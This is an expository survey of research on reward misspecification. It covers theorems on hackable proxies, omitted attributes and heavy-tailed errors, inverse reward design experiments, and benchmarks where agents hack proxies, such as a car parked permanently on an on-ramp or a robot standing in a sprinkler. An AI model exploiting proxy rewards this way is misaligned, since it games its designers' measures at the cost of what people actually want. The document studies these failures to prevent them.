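If a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. One way to find such a proxy is to rotate the reward vector gradually towards one that reverses some pair of policies. The pair must tie before its order flips, and a reward function at the first such tie gives two policies equal value without reversing any pair. There may be few ways to do this. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, only 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings come from a reward function,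 and for each of those 12 a proxy can give equal value to exactly one pair. The result for finite sets gives little assurance during training, because learning algorithms often adjust action probabilities gradually and so pass through stochastic policies.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should use them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate it before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot will not solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition is also binary, so a proxy that correlates almost perfectly with the true reward can count as hackable just as a poor one can.

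Worst-case planning does not make a proxy unhackable either. With finitely many candidate rewards, there is normally a region of policies where the same candidate is the worst case for every policy. Within that region the planner maximises that candidate's return, so the theorem applies again.

But a cautious planner doesn't need unhackability, because it only needs the proxy to get comparisons with a reference policy right, rather than every comparison between policies. If it scores each candidate reward relative to the reference policy, it can always fall back on that policy, so it does at least as well as the reference whenever the true reward is one of the candidates.

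### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage an omission like Alice's can do. In its model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and her utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on fewer than L of these attributes.

If this process converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

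Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only, and the system starts at invented values of 3 for those two and 6.4 for the others. Optimising the proxy first moves all four attributes towards 5, which raises utility. It then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero, assuming they cannot be negative. By then the proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1, and utility has fallen from its initial 18.8 to 14.1.

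The main theorem is that the loss has no limit if and only if, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). "No limit" here means that for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute, there is a level B such that if the omitted attribute's lower limit is below B, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or less.

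Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed 0, and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. The best state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. A robot that maximises x alone lowers y as far as possible. Utility falls to about −148 if y can fall to −5, and to about −22,000 if y can fall to −10. If utility were x + y instead, the robot could trade y for x indefinitely without loss. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, so the theorem would not guarantee harm.

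The result depends heavily on competition for resources. A robot gains nothing by damaging something its proxy omits if the damage frees no resources it can use. The theorem also describes the limit of optimisation and does not show when harm begins. In the recommendation example, harm begins only after a period of improvement.

A reward-uncertainty method can avoid this theorem's conclusion only if its hypothesis space includes the missing attribute. The average and the minimum of finitely many continuous, strictly increasing functions are also continuous and strictly increasing. So if every candidate ignores y, the theorem applies whether the robot averages over the candidates or plans for the worst of them.

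The outcome is very different if some candidate utility includes y. If the robot gives probability p to the true utility and 1 − p to a version without y, maximising the average yields a true utility of −(√p + 1/√p). This is −2.12 when p is 0.5 and −10.1 when p is 0.01, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. A worst-case planner plans as though y matters and reaches the optimum of −2 for any positive p, provided it takes that candidate into account. In this example, giving even a small probability to the candidate that includes y prevents most of the damage, but that candidate must also correctly specify how quickly low values of y become harmful.

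### Errors with heavy tails

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to keep a new policy near a reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) argues that this penalty fails when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. A new policy copies the reference policy, except that with a small probability q it picks an outcome whose error exceeds t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5 × q × t, while the KL divergence is at most q × 3 ln t. Setting q to 1/√t gives the following figures:

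| Error threshold t | How often the policy seeks out such errors | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence, at most | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0055 | 0 |

The proxy gain grows without limit while the divergence from the reference policy shrinks towards zero, so a heavier penalty on divergence doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the proxy's errors. Because these errors are independent of the true reward, the agent's true reward stays at the level of the reference policy it started from.

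If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 150 would require a KL divergence of at least 11,250, and the penalty would easily prevent it. The χ² measure from the correlation bounds also detects the heavy-tailed case, reaching about 100 million in the first row.

A posterior can help here if the agent models the errors correctly. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve and errors are heavy-tailed. An agent that models both correctly treats a proxy reward of 10,000 as almost certainly an error, and its estimate of the true reward stays near the average. An agent that assumes bell-shaped errors with the same spread as the true reward estimates 5,000 and pursues it. An agent using IRD's likelihood would not discount extreme proxy rewards enough, because that likelihood treats mistakes that lose a lot of true reward as exponentially unlikely.

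### How many bits safety requires

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures a proxy by its *mutual information* with the true reward, the average number of bits by which seeing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If Alice's true reward were equally likely to be any of eight functions, a proxy that identified it would carry 3 bits, while the lawnmower file would carry none. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the proxy depends only on that message, the mutual information is at most k bits.

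Mutual information between a proxy and the true reward does not measure how well an agent does by maximising the proxy. A proxy equal to the true reward with its sign flipped carries as much information as the true reward itself, but maximising it gives the worst possible result. A proxy must therefore carry some minimum number of bits to be safe, but meeting that bound does not guarantee safety.

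The agent in the paper knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy whose outcomes score highest on the proxy. True rewards are between −1 and 1. The paper defines catastrophe using two reference values:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
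- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises the best reward function that somebody could choose with no such knowledge. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the right images.

The paper assumes V̄ is at least 0 and writes σ̄ for the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. A safety threshold V† can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to the contemporary value, and average performance below it counts as catastrophic.

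The main theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcome distributions are attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. If the agent's performance is at least V†, then

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For each outcome, consider the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about in each possible environment, averaged over those environments. The largest such average across outcomes is p.

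The paper explains the theorem with a simplified case, which is illustrated here with numbers that are not from the paper. Suppose each outcome is safe (worth 1) with probability 0.001 and otherwise worth 0, and each is attainable with probability one in a million. Ninety per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes, so a policy chosen blindly is worth 0.9. In the simplified case, the bound holds with V̄ instead of V̄ + σ̄/2. If V† is 0.5, D is about 4 bits, so the proxy must carry about 4 million bits.

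The factor of a million arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. The proof divides the outcomes into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the proxy has to identify good outcomes in all of them. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. It bases these figures on an interpretation of the formula and does not measure them.

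The theorem's most questionable assumption is that rewards are independent, so learning that one route through lava is bad gives no information about the next. The theorem does not apply to Alice, whose reward is linear in its features. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, about 33 bits specify her reward completely, but they are useful only if those ten features are the right ones.

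A second theorem allows some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound is the same, except that p now refers to reaching a group instead of a single outcome. The paper argues that grouping won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, so p would be just as small. That seems doubtful for broad groups. Alice's robot can nearly always find some route without lava, even if any particular route is rarely available. The theorems therefore don't fully support the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development.

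The proof covers one kind of agent with a posterior. It replaces the proxy with the average true reward given the proxy, and shows that an agent maximising this average does at least as well as one that takes the proxy literally. However, interpreting a proxy adds no information to it, so this agent needs just as many bits.

But this agent learns about rewards only from the proxy. Suppose another agent has a correct prior, updates on both the proxy and the environment, and then maximises expected true reward. It can still follow the policy that is best when nothing is known, so on average it cannot do worse than the contemporary value, however few bits the proxy carries. This follows from the definitions, but neither theorem states it. In the simplified case, the first agent with an uninformative proxy is indifferent among all attainable outcomes and picks one by an arbitrary rule. Most policies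 are safe, and the second agent can use that fact to choose one.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same three researchers, gives reasons to expect useful evidence of this kind in the real world. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves and continue to improve them, and they evolved to want things their environment contains, such as oxygen. The state of the world without the agent is therefore evidence about the true reward. The argument for the second agent still requires a correct prior and does not extend to one that is only approximately right.

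### Limiting the agent's capability

The remedy in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The agent starts by choosing uniformly among the policies that are tied for best when nothing is known. It then shifts probability towards those with higher proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty, and a parameter λ controls how strongly it pursues the proxy.

The theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and a positive probability that some of the starting policies are truly better than others. Under these assumptions, for any positive number of bits K, there is a proxy carrying at most K bits and a λ above 0 for which the agent does better than the contemporary value.

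For example, suppose an agent has two familiar policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and no idea which is which. A proxy that identifies the better one 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information, but an agent limited to these two policies can use it to raise its average value from 0.5 to 0.6. If the agent could also pursue millions of unfamiliar outcomes, its choice would depend on the proxy's scores for those outcomes, and 0.03 bits would be far too little to guide it.

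The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It gives no method for finding them and does not cover every weak proxy. The proof uses a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, so the result is consistent with the failure of KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors, and it gives no assurance about systematic mistakes such as a missing lava term.

### A scale for catastrophe

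Under the correlation framework, knocking over a vase and destroying a city both count as reward hacking if the agent does worse than the reference policy, even though the scale of harm is very different. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* offers a scale with two fixed points. The *baseline value* is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected true return of a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences. Formally, this sequence is independent of the true reward and comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program.

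For any η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if it is at most

η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. In the paper's 48-by-48 gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it has undone half of the advantage people would have had without it.

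The paper also gives an example from Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with air. Either would destroy a city that somebody had spent years building, but would almost never produce the city they would hate most, which in the paper's example is one made of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore bad but not the worst possible, which fits an agent that is indifferent to people rather than malicious.

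In an early version of the paper on consequentialist objectives, the researchers first defined the lower point as the return of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. They now consider that definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment. The primordial value has the same weakness. The new definition depends instead on the programming language, although they expect ordinary languages to give consistent results.

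Because the scale uses expected performance, it doesn't distinguish a guaranteed small loss from a small chance of a total loss. A design that matches the baseline 99% of the time and falls to the orthogonal value 1% of the time is 0.01-catastrophic, the same as one that always loses 1% of the advantage. The definition also does not predict which agents will cause catastrophes.

### Revising the proxy

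A designer who can change the proxy while the robot is working is in a better position, but this ability alone guarantees nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person regularly observes the state of the world and can then supply a new proxy or switch the robot off. The robot might still sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain before the person can react, so in the worst case the best choice is to switch it off immediately.

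They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up omitted attributes only to improve the proxy and wastes nothing. They also assume that utility is concave and the resource constraint convex, so each further trade of one attribute for another is less worthwhile. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the extra utility it provides per unit of resources. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and values them correctly given the current levels of the others, then any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. If the person updates the proxy often enough, utility rises steadily until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy.

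In the recommendation example, utility is at first most sensitive to revenue and engagement because they are the scarcest attributes, so a proxy containing only those two is the right initial choice. If they rise together while the other two fall by the same amount, all four reach 5. Utility is then equally sensitive to each, and the person should stop the robot. With this supervision, the proxy can lead to the optimal utility of 20, compared with 14.1 when nobody intervenes.

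If the robot can also hold all omitted attributes constant, the person can reach the optimum in general by repeatedly choosing a proxy that contains the most and least sensitive attributes. But the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. Either method requires the person to recognise what matters most at each moment and the robot to let her change the proxy.

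Revision can also greatly reduce the number of bits a designer has to provide, though how much depends on what the agent can ask. In the simplified case, the designer needed 4 million bits because they had to specify the proxy before anyone knew which outcomes would be attainable. Once the agent has learned this, the designer can identify a safe, attainable outcome with about 10 bits, since one in a thousand is safe. If the agent can only propose attainable outcomes at random and ask whether each one is safe, it will need about a thousand questions on average.

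*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists feedback, questions and learning from the environment as ways to reduce what the designer must specify in advance, but leaves open when continual updating can prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their guarantees for a person who chooses each new proxy correctly, not for an agent that infers the reward from her choices. None of these theorems shows what happens when an IRD agent with an imperfect prior plans cautiously and decides for itself when to ask.

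## Simulation experiments with proxies that worked in training

Simulations can test cases the theorems don't cover, such as agents that plan cautiously or choose their own questions. The experiments on inverse reward design (IRD) and its extensions mostly favour the agent, because either the proxy works in training or a simulated designer chooses proxies much as the agent expects.

### Lavaland

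Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in *Lavaland*, a gridworld version of Alice's problem. Its training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps add 5% lava and keep the same ratio of dirt to grass (66.5% to 28.5%). The researchers compared how often a robot touched lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used IRD with worst-case planning, measured as a share of runs.

In the side-effect condition, the robot has a detector for every terrain, including lava, but the training map gives it no evidence about lava's weight.

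The reward-hacking condition gives the robot two sensors, A and B, which each report grass, dirt or target and always agree in training. On the test map, lava reads as grass on sensor A and as the target on sensor B, so a robot that literally follows a proxy based on sensor B goes into the lava. An IRD robot can't tell from training which sensor should count. It plans for the worst candidate reward function, in which only sensor A counts, so it heads for a tile that both sensors report as the target. The condition imitates the boat race, with the two sensors standing for points and winning.

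The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions. (The paper plots the shares without stating them in its text.)

A harder version removes the terrain detectors. The robot receives 50 numbers for each tile, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these reward values into a proxy in two ways.

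One proxy was a linear reward fit directly to the raw observations, using 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. The results were similar to those with detectors. Many linear rewards produce the same routes in training but assign different values to observations that look like lava, so a worst-case planner avoids those tiles without needing to identify them as lava.

The other way was to train a classifier that labels each tile as dirt, grass or target, and then put the reward on the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier has to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and a single lava tile labelled as the target is enough to attract a literal robot. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each map had ten lava tiles and each tile had an independent 10% chance of being labelled as the target, 65% of maps would have at least one such tile. The IRD robot tries to explain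 the training behaviour with a reward that is linear in the raw observations, but that behaviour came from labels that are a non-linear function of the observations. The robot therefore has to find a reward that fits at all, and also work out which parts of that reward are uncertain.

The experiment did not vary how well the proxy worked in training, so it does not test IRD on a bad proxy. The paper describes Alice's proxy as one that performs well in training, but in the two conditions with detectors the researchers picked the proxy uniformly at random. Some of those proxies may have led to bad driving even on the training map, and the results don't separate them from the rest.

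The outcome measure would probably not have revealed a difference anyway. In the side-effect condition, the robot avoids lava however bad the proxy is, and a robot that never moved would also get a perfect score. The Lavaland experiments are therefore good evidence that IRD can recognise what training left undetermined, but almost no evidence that the robot learns the right things from what training did contain. The researchers also chose their planner after a preliminary comparison on the same two conditions, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

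In a 2026 gridworld with one unknown tile, Bajgar and colleagues checked their posterior for that tile against samples from the true posterior and found a good match, but this experiment doesn't test a written proxy either.

### Asking the designer to choose between proxies

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the designer repeatedly chooses from small sets of proxies, and the agent picks each set so that it expects to learn as much as possible about the true reward from her choice. It scores a set by taking its uncertainty about what she will choose and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the true reward. Suppose two proxies would make the ticket assistant buy the same flight. Her choice between them is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but it would still be a coin toss if the agent knew the true reward, so the set scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the proxies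 lead to different flights, and half of the candidate rewards clearly favour one flight and half clearly favour the other, the set scores nearly 1 bit.

Checking every possible set takes too long, because a pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million sets of five. The agent instead builds a set one proxy at a time, always adding the most informative one, which takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets.

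The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that it should approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment and then planned in 100 new ones, using the mean of its posterior. A comparison agent used ordinary IRD, in which the designer chose from all 10,000 available proxies at once.

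The single large choice gave better results at first. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to lower regret in the new environments, even though the researchers let the IRD designer repeat her choice 20 times. Repeating it helps little because she answers the same question each time, whereas small sets also reveal how she ranks the second-best behaviours. Choosing the sets actively also worked better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty fell.

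The designer can also answer by adjusting the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixes the others. This worked even when the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features and the designer could only write linear rewards, because the agent learns from the behaviour that her choices produce. But the agent's hypothesis space had to include interactions. When the agent assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret, as the theory of misspecified models predicts.

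Asking the designer to choose between proxies greatly reduces the need for a good first proxy. Suppose the best proxy Alice can write produces training behaviour that scores 10 points below the best possible on the true reward. Ordinary IRD assumes that she rejected every better proxy on purpose, so it draws the wrong conclusion. If the agent instead asks her to choose between that proxy and one that scores 12 points below the best, it correctly concludes only that she prefers the less bad of the two.

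The designer must still be able to tell which of the available behaviours is better, and the features she cares about must appear in training. The experiments guaranteed both conditions and also made the agent's assumptions correct. A program played the designer, choosing with a competence β of 0.5, the same value the agent assumed, and the researchers drew the true reward from the agent's own list of candidates. Larger sets of options reduced regret faster overall, but this result assumes that the designer chooses from them just as accurately as from smaller ones, which the paper calls unrealistic.

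*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) also studies questions to the designer, using targeted explanations to recover misaligned rewards.

### A separate proxy for each environment

A designer who wants one reward function to work in five environments often finds that fixing it for one breaks it for another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets her write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods.

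This paper tested the method on people, unlike the work with simulated designers. In one study, 30 participants recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five gridworld maps. Each participant designed a separate reward for each map and a single reward for all five. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new maps. In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso.

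Averaged over both studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the gridworld study, the average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Part of this gain could have come from the inference instead of the separate design, so the researchers also treated each participant's joint reward as evidence, as IRD does. This led to less regret than taking the joint reward literally, though separate rewards still did better. This result is useful for IRD because people, not a program, wrote the proxies. The robot planned with the mean of its posterior, so the improvement came from a better estimate of the reward, not from caution.

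Three follow-up studies with 80 people each varied the gridworld task:

| What varied | Clearest advantage for separate rewards | Little or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| How many reward functions produce the right route on each map | Many do: clearly lower regret | Few do: the difference in regret was not significant |
| How many of the five terrain types appear on each map | Three or four | Two or all five |
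| Number of maps | Five: less time needed | Three, seven or nine: no significant saving in time, though regret was still lower |

Across the follow-ups, the average reduction fell to 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Each of the five maps in the original gridworld study lacked some terrain types, the situation that suits separate design best, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to what a designer should expect.

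Both studies made it easy to write a proxy that worked in training. Participants saw the route that a hidden true reward would produce and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. They didn't have to decide what they wanted, and they could see at once whether they had succeeded. The researchers showed the route so that everybody would aim at the same goal, and they acknowledge that real designers have no route to copy.

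In theory, using several environments should also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of evidence about a reward narrow it down further together than either does alone, provided that each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. Most kinds of evidence from a single environment seem to leave the same rewards possible, so the paper suggests combining evidence from several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the work on transferable rewards and analyzes how many samples its algorithm needs.

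### Two proxies that conflict

Multiplying likelihoods works badly when the sources contradict each other. Suppose one source puts the weight on cake at 10 and another puts it at −10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The product is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The agent is now more certain than either source was, even though 0 is ten of the sources' standard deviations away from both estimates.

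Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that the agent should become less certain when its sources confidently disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviours that two rewards produce instead of combining the rewards' weights. The agent simulates a batch of routes, drawing on each reward in randomly chosen proportions. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole batch, and this reward becomes one candidate. The agent repeats the process with new proportions to build a distribution of candidates.

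The average feature counts under each candidate are a blend of the counts under the two original rewards. Because true return is linear in those counts, following any candidate earns at least as much as following the worse of the two originals. If the originals would earn 10 and −4, every candidate earns between −4 and 10. This guarantee applies to the environment in which the agent simulated the routes. In a new environment, candidates that produced the same behavior may produce different behavior, so the guarantee does not extend to lava. It is also of little use if both originals are bad.

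A variant, MIRD-IF, is for cases where individual weights may be wrong. It builds new rewards by taking each weight from either of the two original rewards, then combines the behaviours that all these new rewards produce. If the originals differ on 20 features, there are about a million such rewards.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a toy kitchen, where the agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any step. The agent's planner penalises actions that would stop it from doing well under other candidate rewards. In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the second gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. The MIRD agent made dough, since pasta wasn't the best choice under either reward. The MIRD-IF agent left the flour alone, because combining the first reward's zero weight on toast with the second's zero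 weight on cake produces a reward that gives points only for pasta.

Which agent was right depends on how the rewards are wrong. If each reward leads to sensible behaviour for its own task, making dough is useful progress. If individual weights in the rewards are corrupted, pasta might be what Alice wants, and the agent that made dough can no longer make it. The flour and the two rewards are the same in both cases, so no method could choose correctly in both without knowing more about the errors.

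Another test gave toast a reward of 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. An agent that added the rewards always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast just because its reward was larger, although they sometimes did nothing when making dough would have kept both options open.

MIRD assumes that each reward led to near-optimal behaviour in training for its own task. If both rewards are wrong in the same way and produce the same harmful behaviour, every MIRD candidate will produce it too. The experiments used mostly hand-written rewards and only five random seeds per result, so they illustrate the trade-offs between methods but provide little evidence of how often real proxies conflict in each way.

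### Looking for environments where the proxy fails

Most designers revise a reward when they come across a case it handles badly. In work by He and Dragan, the robot searches for such cases during development, so that the designer sees them before deployment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is another paper on this cycle of revision.

The test was a driving task in which a car must merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. In each round, the robot sampled 64 of about 274,000 possible development scenes and showed the most informative one to the designer, who then revised the proxy. Choosing each scene took about four minutes of computation.

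With a simulated designer, the robot's own proposals led to lower regret than showing random scenes or the most crowded ones. Planning with the resulting posterior mean also beat planning with the designer's latest proxy. The method often proposed scenes where the current reward did badly, although it doesn't look for failures directly. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road, a scene that a designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped.

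The method worked even though the simulated designer was much less competent than the robot assumed. The robot used a β of 1, while the designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of scenes seen so far. However, the designer's errors were random, so they tended to cancel out over several rounds. A designer who repeatedly makes the same mistake would be a harder test.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding or leaving the road. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. A developer who searched only for rule violations would have overlooked some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures, including several in which the car narrowly missed another.

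This method can start from a poor proxy, because the designer will revise it. But some reward within the robot's hypothesis space must produce good behaviour in every scene, and the designer must be able to find proxies that work in the scenes she has seen. The development scenes must also cover what the car will meet later. The experiment guaranteed this, because the roughly 91,000 deployment scenes had the same cars and cones as the development scenes, and the other cars started in a narrower range of positions.

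So the robot could propose a map with lava to Alice only if somebody had put lava into the simulator, no matter how many maps it searched. She could then add a lava feature to her reward, and the robot would recompute its posterior from every proxy she had written so far.

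## Simulation experiments with badly misspecified proxies

In the experiments on Lavaland and its successors, either the proxy worked in training or the designer could correct it as she went along. Other experiments start with proxies that lead to harmful behaviour even in the environment they were designed for. An agent using inverse reward design (IRD) would infer from such a proxy that the designer wanted the harmful behaviour. These experiments therefore test other remedies, mostly keeping the agent close to a reference policy or correcting the proxy with human feedback.

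### Four shared benchmarks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned existing simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and diabetes into tests of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later used all three, along with a small gridworld about watering tomatoes that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In the two later papers, the benchmarks work like this:

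| Environment | What the agent controls | True reward | Proxy | What the agent does when it optimises the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A few self-driving cars where an on-ramp joins a highway | Short commutes | High average speed | Stops a car on the ramp for good, so that highway traffic never has to slow down |
| Pandemic | The level of lockdown restrictions | Few infections, light restrictions, low political cost | The same without the political cost | Imposes restrictions before the public sees a reason for them |
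| Glucose | Insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Low health risk | Low cost of treatment | Saves on insulin while the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range |
| Tomatoes | A robot that waters plants | Number of watered tomatoes | The same, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered | Goes to the sprinkler instead of the plants |

How much the proxy differs from the true reward varies widely between environments. In the tomato gridworld, the proxy's only error is the bonus in one place. In the version of the pandemic environment that Liu and colleagues describe, the true reward is the proxy plus a political cost, which has the same weight as infections. The two traffic rewards share terms for smooth acceleration and the distance between cars, but one uses average speed and the other uses commute time. The two glucose rewards have no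 terms in common.

Each environment also has a reference policy. The traffic policy imitates a standard model of human driving, and the glucose policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. The pandemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. For the tomato environment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't train a policy this way.

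The researchers wanted proxies that fail, and Laidlaw and colleagues even tuned the training so that an unrestrained agent would reliably hack the reward. We can therefore use these benchmarks to compare remedies, but not to estimate how often a designer's proxy is this bad.

### Wrong weights and missing quantities

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies, including two for Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. They sorted the proxies into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy contains the right quantities but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a merge.

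Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward: only one of the four misweighted proxies, but three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. Nine proxies is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense for reward-uncertainty methods. An agent can still build the true reward from the features it has if the designer got only the weights wrong, but not if she left out a feature, however unsure the agent is about the weights.

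The number of harmless proxies depends on how hard the agent optimises. Pan and colleagues list as harmless an Atari proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Whether a proxy is badly misspecified also depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues used the glucose rewards the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and the patient's cost of treatment as the true reward. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. Their larger models used so much insulin that the treatment cost more, but they also lowered the patient's risk, so a doctor would probably call the result a success.

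### Stronger agents exploit more

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five harmful cases, the change was abrupt. When the proxy reward used average speed in place of commute time, small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the cars around them, while networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

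Factors other than size also mattered. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More accurate information about infections had a similar but slight effect in the pandemic simulation.

This creates a problem that IRD's formula doesn't account for. Suppose Alice tests her traffic proxy on a small network, watches the car merge politely, and approves. A stronger agent then receives the same proxy and uses its own planner to work out how it would behave in training. It finds that it would park on the ramp, and it wrongly infers that Alice approved of this behavior, which she never saw. To prevent this mistake, the record of her test would have to include which agent she used.

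A designer can also fail to notice that a proxy is bad when the agent is weak. If she tests only small networks and sees their true performance improve with size, she has no warning of the size at which it will collapse.

### Correlation did not prevent hacking

Agents hacked these proxies even though most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training, and again over 30 runs of the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases it was high for both policies, though lower for the second.

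The one exception was merging traffic, where average speed had a *negative* correlation with the true reward. The proxies with negative correlations led to the most hacking, and those with very high correlations led to none.

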